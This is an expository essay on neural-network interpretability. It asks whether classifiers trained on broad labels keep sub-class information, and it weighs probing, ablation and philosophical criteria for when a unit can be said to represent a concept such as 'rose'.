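| | Rose 1 | Rose 2 | Tulip 1 | Tulip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Unit B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| A + B | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Under the single-vote rule, each unit gets one rose and one tulip, so both votes are tied. No cut-off on A alone separates the flowers, because its activations in descending order belong to a tulip, a rose, a tulip and a rose. The same is true of B. But the two activations add up to 6 for every rose and 10 for every tulip, so a later layer that added them could separate the flowers.

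The average rule does detect a difference here, although it labels both units "tulip". If any weighted sum of activations separates two sub-classes, their averages must differ in at least one unit. But with many units, each difference can be too small to notice. Suppose the averages for roses and tulips differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in every unit, and the units vary independently. The best cut-off on one unit is right for 54% of pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding up 100 such units raises this to 84%, and adding up 400 raises it to 98%.

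### What networks keep when trained on broad labels

Real networks appear to keep this kind of information. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained AlexNet on 127 broad ImageNet classes, then identified a picture's finer class from the pictures with the most similar activations. For classes that were not among the 127, this was only about 15% less accurate than with a network trained directly on the fine classes.

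In *Grafit*, Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) later used the same labels as Li and colleagues, training an ordinary ResNet-50 on the 20 super-classes of CIFAR-100. For each test picture, they found the training pictures with the most similar activations and chose the sub-class best represented among them, giving closer matches more weight. This method picked the right sub-class out of all 100 for 71.8% of pictures, without using the true super-class. Even the competing units in the vote experiment scored only 43.96%.

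The two numbers come from different networks, and the similarity search could use the sub-class labels of 50,000 training pictures. But the result shows that ordinary training on these super-classes, with no competition between units, can leave plenty of information about the sub-classes in the network. The amount depends on the training procedure. A similar earlier baseline had reached 54.2%, and Touvron and colleagues attribute their improvement to better training.

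One might expect long training to erase such differences. Late in training, a network's last-layer activations for all the pictures in a class often converge towards a single point, which researchers call *neural collapse*. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether anything survives this. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 until its activations had collapsed into five clusters. Their test had four steps:

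1. Reduce each picture's activations to two coordinates.
2. Split each merged class into two clusters without using the original labels.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict these clusters from the full activations.
4. Score it on test pictures, using the best match between clusters and original classes.

The classifier was over 93% accurate, about as good as a network trained on all ten labels. Each apparently collapsed cluster still contained two smaller ones, which remained visible after 1,000 passes through the training pictures.

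When Yang and colleagues used the official super-classes of CIFAR-100, the network only partly separated the sub-classes. In "vehicles 1", it kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but bicycles and motorcycles overlapped with each other. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. The network separated the sub-classes much better when the researchers grouped all 100 at random.

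In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found the same pattern in ImageNet pictures. They trained networks on super-classes and then clustered the activations within each super-class. With natural super-classes, the clusters matched the real sub-classes poorly, though better than chance. The match was much closer when they assigned sub-classes to super-classes at random.

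Nguyen and Kornblith also used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of a layer's activations and learns the weights from sub-class labels. Its accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer, while the quality of the clusters went up and down. A layer can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Like clustering, the single-vote rule sorts pictures into groups before anyone looks at their sub-class labels, so it can miss a distinction that a probe would find. Repeated training runs produced clusters of similar quality but very different members.

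### Selective units in other layers

The fourth premise depends on the assumption that anything missing from the penultimate layer is missing everywhere. Li and colleagues tested 100 units, each computing a weighted sum of 640 channel values from the previous layer. They didn't label those channels, or any in earlier layers.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer searched every layer of ordinary networks trained on the same super-classes. They found their rocket unit in that search, and few other sub-classes had a unit nearly as selective. On their measure, a selectivity of 1 means that a suitable cut-off correctly sorts 84% of a sub-class and 84% of the rest of its super-class, provided the unit's values for each group follow a bell curve.

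Picking the best of roughly 2,000 units can't have inflated these scores much. With 500 training pictures per sub-class, the best of 2,000 useless units would typically have a selectivity of about 0.09.

The measure correlates with test accuracy across 192 training configurations, which also suggests that it captures something real. The correlation was 0.71 using the 30 most selective units for each sub-class and 0.69 using just one. Network size can't explain the correlation, even though larger networks offer more units to choose from, because Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer varied one setting at a time. When only the learning rate changed, the correlation was 0.88. These results don't show that separating sub-classes makes a network more accurate, since better training could improve both.

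In the three networks tracked through training, selectivity and accuracy on the training pictures rose together, first in the early passes and again around the 150th. The networks therefore seem to have developed these distinctions while learning the super-classes, rather than passing on differences already present in the pictures.

### When sub-class features stay weak

The negative conclusion may be nearly true in some conditions. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* that training on broad labels can leave a network almost unable to detect sub-class features.

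In their model, each picture is a set of patches. Some patches show a common feature that the whole super-class shares, some show a feature specific to the sub-class, and the rest are noise. Suppose the super-class has k sub-classes of equal size. Every training picture in it contains the common feature, but only one in k contains a given sub-class feature. The network starts with similar responses to both, and its response to the common feature then grows about k times as fast. Once the common feature is enough to classify the training pictures, the errors are small and learning slows down. The final responses are roughly

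response to a sub-class feature ≈ response to the common feature ÷ k

When k is large, the sub-class response is close to zero. The proof covers a two-layer network and assumes that there are many sub-classes and that every training picture contains the common feature. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions exaggerate the effect. CIFAR-100 has only five sub-classes per super-class, so even if the formula applied, the response would be a fifth as strong, which a probe might still detect.

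Yang and colleagues also study a small network, and they prove that training leaves two clusters of inputs with the same label clearly separated in the hidden layer. This looks like the opposite of Hong and colleagues' result, but the two proofs are compatible because they assume different data. The clusters in Yang and colleagues' model have no feature in common, so the network has to learn each one separately. In Hong and colleagues' model, one shared feature is enough for the whole super-class.

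Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, call the relevant property *boundary redundancy*. A network that has to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks can use features such as paws and wheels. Redundancy is high because the task doesn't require a boundary between cats and dogs. If the groups are cats with trucks and dogs with cars, the task does require that boundary, so redundancy is low. In small networks, training on the four separate classes never improved accuracy on a high-redundancy task but consistently improved it on a low-redundancy one. Pirovano and colleagues measured accuracy on the broad task, so their result supports this explanation only indirectly.

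Most natural super-classes are probably somewhere in between. Flowers share petals, but a network may still use colours and shapes that differ between roses and sunflowers. Crabs and lobsters have more in common, so a network that only has to classify both as invertebrates has less need to separate them.

How clearly the smaller clusters appear also depends on the network's design. Yang and colleagues found them in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design. Nguyen and Kornblith found weaker sub-class clusters in vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, than in ResNets of similar accuracy.

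Networks trained on broad labels also learn different representations from those trained on fine labels, not just blurred versions of them. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on between 2 and 64 broad classes of ImageNet pictures. With as few as eight classes, the networks matched people's judgements of which objects are similar better than a network trained on 1,000 classes did. Keeping only the main directions of variation in the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the results. The closer match to people's judgements could come largely from broad groupings, so it isn't evidence that the networks separated similar sub-classes. But the findings are a reason not to expect the same units, or the same names, in networks trained on broad and fine labels.

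### Testing for a missing distinction

The control network's result supports only the claim that its 100 penultimate units didn't divide the pictures by sub-class. An experimenter who wants to claim more could count how many units won any pictures, then train a linear probe on each layer and score it on new pictures.

A low probe score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The pixels already contain whatever distinguishes a rose from a tulip, so the question is how easily a later layer can use that information. Probing an untrained network shows how much is easy to read without any learning, and probing a network trained on the sub-classes shows what the same design can achieve.

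*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind with iNaturalist photographs, which are labelled by biological family, genus and species. A wide network trained only on families kept enough detail for a probe to predict the species with 42.9% accuracy. A version with a narrow layer kept less, even when the probe was given the true family and only had to choose among its species. A network trained on species did best. The study also trained a probe on shuffled species labels to check that the result didn't come from the probe alone.

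## What more it takes for a unit to represent a concept

A vote or a probe can show that activations carry information about roses. To say that a unit *represents* roses is usually to claim more. The word can mean very little in machine learning, where people often call any intermediate activation a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses it as philosophers of cognitive science do, for something that helps to explain what a system does. She proposes three conditions, which for a unit and roses would be:

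1. *Information.* The unit's activations carry information about whether a picture shows a rose.
2. *Use.* The network uses that information to do its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The unit can be wrong, so a high activation for something other than a rose can count as an error.

Harding wrote these conditions for language models and for whole patterns of activations, and she offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition. Freiesleben (2023) gives two similar conditions in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it alters the role the concept plays in the model's predictions.

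### Carrying information

Information in this sense is the drop in uncertainty about the label once someone knows the activation:

information = H(rose) − H(rose | activation)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no label with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first section's invented unit was active for 60 of 100 roses and 140 of 9,900 other pictures. Knowing only that 1% of the pictures show roses leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether a given picture shows one. Also knowing whether the unit is active reduces this to 0.055 bits on average, a drop of about a third.

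This condition is easy to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a version that requires only that the amount of information be more than zero. A unit that is active for every picture except those of roses carries all the information there is about whether a picture shows a rose, yet a majority vote would never name it "rose".

### Using the information

A network may not use all the information in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for probes, which researchers can sometimes address by changing the activations and observing the effect.

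A unit can also have an effect without the information it carries being used. Yetman imagines someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk, a task in which the map's information about streets plays no part.

The network that Li and colleagues trained on super-classes is a less obvious case. Suppose each of its five flower units responds best to a different flower, and a picture of a rose gives the rose unit an activation of 0.66 and the others 0.09, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.03. The flower score is the highest of these, 0.66. If someone then shuffles the five numbers among the units, separately for every picture, the units no longer carry any information about which flower a picture shows, but every flower score stays the same.

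Harding tests whether a network uses information about a property by reducing that information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. Here the output doesn't get worse, so the network doesn't use the difference between roses and tulips. It does use the rose unit to recognise roses as flowers, because switching that unit off would lower this picture's flower score from 0.66 to 0.09. An experimenter who only switched units off would find a loss specific to roses, even though no later step distinguishes roses from tulips.

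### Being wrong

*Use and usability* (2026) illustrates the third condition with someone wearing prism glasses, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's internal states carry as much information about the scene as those of someone without the glasses, so the amount of information can't explain why the wearer is making a mistake.

The standard for a correct representation has to come from something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, one family of theories derives it from a thing's function. For a classifier, the obvious source of a function is the task it was trained to do, and Harding bases her test on this idea. Her example is a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The test changes the activations so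 that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving other properties alone. If the model's answer then improves, the original activations misrepresented the word.

Suppose a red pepper strongly activates the rose unit, and the network answers "flowers". If lowering the activation to its usual level for peppers changes the answer to "fruit and vegetables", the activation was an error. But when a red tulip activates the rose unit, "flowers" is the right answer, so correcting the activation can't improve it. If the network's only task is to name the super-class, responding to a tulip as if it were a rose is therefore an error only according to the experimenter's label.

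Yetman would drop this condition, because a map's accuracy doesn't determine whether its user succeeds. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right works perfectly for a driver who stays on them, and a perfect map leads someone astray if they hold it the wrong way round. Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, since a map should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city.

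These are reasonable objections to a general theory of representation, but the third condition is worth keeping for naming units. Without it, an experimenter can protect any label by widening it. If peppers activate the rose unit, the experimenter can rename it a "rose or pepper" unit and no longer count its response to peppers as an error.

### Red petals and garden backgrounds

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes attempts by Jerry Fodor and others to solve it. Fodor proposed that wrong responses depend on right ones, but not the other way round. If a unit stands for roses, peppers activate it only because roses do. It could stop responding to peppers and still respond to roses, but if it stopped responding to roses, it would stop responding to peppers too.

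The idea also applies to stand-in cues, which are features that usually accompany roses. Suppose a unit gets the label "rose" because it detects red petals, or gardens, where most of the roses in the probing set were photographed. Roses then activate the unit only because red petals or gardens do, so by Fodor's standard the unit represents the cue.

Freiesleben gives a similar example. If basketballs are the only orange things in a collection, a direction that researchers identify with "basketball" may really stand for "orange". More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help. The experimenter needs pictures in which the cue and the object come apart:

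| Picture | If the unit detects roses | If it detects red petals | If it detects gardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red rose in a garden | active | active | active |
| White rose in a vase | active | inactive | inactive |
| Red tulip in a vase | inactive | active | inactive |
| Lawn and hedge, no flowers | inactive | inactive | active |

A vote on pictures like the one in the first row can't separate the three possibilities, but the other rows can. The name "rose" is justified to the extent that the unit responds when roses are present and not otherwise. A rose unit can still rely on cues, since a network has only pixels to work with and people recognise roses by their petals too. A unit that combines petal shape, thorns and leaves well enough to pass all four rows can justifiably be called a rose unit. If it passes only for red and pink roses, a narrower name would fit.

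The harder cases are those where the cue and the object almost always occur together. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. It observes that people disagree about the answer but are reluctant to accept that there isn't one. Harding, however, thinks it may be indeterminate which of two properties a network represents if they go together so closely in the training data that no experiment can change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

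### Switching off selective units

The usual way to test whether a network uses a unit is ablation, which means switching the unit off to see what the network can no longer do. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They first scored each unit's class selectivity, using the measure based on averages that Gale and colleagues later tested. The score runs from 0, for a unit with the same average activation in every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class. They then set one unit at a time to zero for every picture and measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose.

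Selective units mattered no more than others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less. Nearly all of this effect came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were also no more important than others. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes. They concluded that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels, so the result might not extend to features.

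Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage done by switching off a unit. In an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of scene, they switched off a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Switching off a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, even a complete failure to recognise one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points.

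For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, switching off the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. Some of that drop comes from picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes, which would look bad even if the changes were random. Suppose that switching off a unit changes an average of ten pictures per class from right to wrong, and ten from wrong to right, at random. With 200 test pictures per class, the worst-hit class would typically lose between 6 and 7 points.

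Zhou and colleagues had a good control for this. They rotated the layer's axes at random, switched off the resulting directions one at a time, and picked the class with the largest loss in the same way. The losses were smaller than when they switched off the network's own units.

They also tested whether a unit's responses predict its effects. Using three copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights, they fitted a simple classifier to predict which class the network's performance would drop most on when a unit was switched off. On two further copies, the classifier was right for about 38% of units when it used class selectivity and 39% when it used the unit's match with labelled concepts. Because there were 365 classes to choose from, this is strong evidence that what activates a unit is related to what the network uses it for.

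Switching off a unit can also reveal indirect cues that a network uses to recognise objects. In a network trained on ImageNet, switching off a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background worsened recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles the most. The network probably recognises all three partly by the writing on them.

Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. The typical loss for a class was around 8%, and the 50-point loss was an extreme case. Network Dissection linked as many as 37 units in one ResNet to "airplane", and Freiesleben expects that removing all of them would do little to the network's ability to detect airplanes. Zhou and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing random units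 made almost no difference. But they chose the important units by their effects, not their labels, so the prediction about the 37 airplane units remains untested.

Later studies of other kinds of network also disagree. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off an audio model's class-specific neurons harmed classification more than switching off random ones. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examines neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise, in a vision model that reconstructs images. Restoring 36 of them did not improve the reconstruction.

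### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting.

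For a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%, and even at 0.12 accuracy was no worse than with ordinary training. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 while accuracy dropped by only 2%. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, and at the highest setting the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

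Training with the extra term might just move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted sum of activations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed.

This experiment is the basis for the best argument against unit labels. If a network can classify just as well with far less selective units, then classification does not require selective units, and an account built from them may describe a by-product of training. The best argument for the labels is that people want to understand the networks they have. Switching off the bed unit in an ordinary network makes that network worse at recognising bedrooms, whether or not another network could manage without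 such a unit.

These positions are compatible. The penalty also allows some detectors. A unit that detects vertical edges has a selectivity near zero if such edges are equally common in every class, however reliably it detects them. But a wheel detector that responds equally to three classes out of ten, and to none of the others, has a selectivity of 0.64, so the penalty would discourage it.

### How switching off a unit can mislead

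A unit can seem unimportant because another unit has the same effect. Suppose two units each have an activation of 2 for roses and a weight of 3 for "flowers". Together they give "flowers" a score of 12, and the next-best class scores 4. "Flowers" still wins 6 to 4 with either unit switched off, but loses 4 to 0 with both off. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

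Real networks have a lot of this redundancy. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study that found no benefit from selective units when it removed them one at a time, but signs of a benefit when it removed them in groups. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks an image classifier's channels by how strongly each is tied to the tail in one picture of a Birman cat. With 70% of the channels removed, starting with those most tied to the tail, the network still gave Birman cats a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.83 when the order was random and 0.88 when the tail channels went last. The tail channels matter more than the others, but the network can recognise the cats without most of them.

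Networks can also recover through further training. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that retraining repaired most of the damage from removing high-weight neurons, except for a narrow group in the top 0.1%. It also notes that in large networks the effect of a single removal is close to noise.

The opposite mistake is to find an effect and assume that the network was using the unit's information. A unit might have an activation of 5 for every picture and a weight of 2 for "flowers". It carries no information, but it adds 10 to every flower score, and training has adjusted the other weights to allow for this. Switching it off could ruin the network's accuracy on flowers.

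Setting the unit to its average activation, instead of zero, would avoid that problem, but the average may be a value the unit never has for a real picture. Suppose a unit is at zero for 90% of pictures and at 10 for the rest. Its average is 1, and the later layers may respond unpredictably to that unfamiliar value. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. The further a change takes the activations from their normal values, the less it reveals about how the network normally works.

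Switching off a unit also removes everything else the unit contributes. If a unit responds to both roses and fire engines, the loss of accuracy on roses shows that the network depended on the unit, but not that it depended on a separate signal for roses. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and accepting only changes that leave the probes' predictions roughly the same. No one can check every property, so she suggests controlling for those that appear in a plausible rival explanation. For a rose unit, these would obviously include red petals and gardens.

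### Naming a unit after its effects

If ablation can test a name, researchers can also use a unit's effects to choose one. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, did this for units and sparse-autoencoder features in language models. They compared three sources of evidence, each of which a language model turned into a description:

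- the texts that activate the feature most strongly
- the words that the feature's direction favours when multiplied by the model's output weights
- the words whose scores change most when someone artificially raises the feature's activation

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, they had the model being studied write text while they raised the activation of the feature, then of each of two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

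Descriptions did better on the test that matched their source. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, descriptions from the strongest inputs passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the two output methods. For one group of features in Gemma 2, the input-based descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 56% and 55% for the output methods. Combining the sources generally gave the best results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy and that their output methods can describe only what words in the model's vocabulary can express.

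One feature's strongest inputs are about business and competition, and raising its activation makes the model write about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest alone. Among 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for 23% the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for 13% they had no clear connection.

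An output description can also help with features that are never active in the probing set, which a vote can't name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output descriptions and favoured words to write up to 1,600 prompts for each of these features. In the model's main stream of activations, 62% of the features became active on at least one of their prompts, but only 9% did in its other layers.

In image classifiers, a strongly active feature can even count against the answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that this starts to happen in the late layers of a vision transformer, where the features that drive the classification increasingly differ from the most active ones. A label based on the strongest activations would not show this.

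The outgoing weights of a unit in a classifier's penultimate layer show its effects directly, but they can only justify labels that are classes the network was trained to predict. In a network trained on the 20 super-classes of CIFAR-100, they could justify the label "flowers" but not "rose". A more informative label gives both what activates the unit and what the network recognises less accurately without it. For the bed unit, this would be "beds, used to recognise youth hostels and bedrooms". A rose unit could be labelled "roses, used to recognise flowers", provided that white roses activate it, red tulips don't, and switching it off reduces the network's accuracy on roses more than on other flowers.
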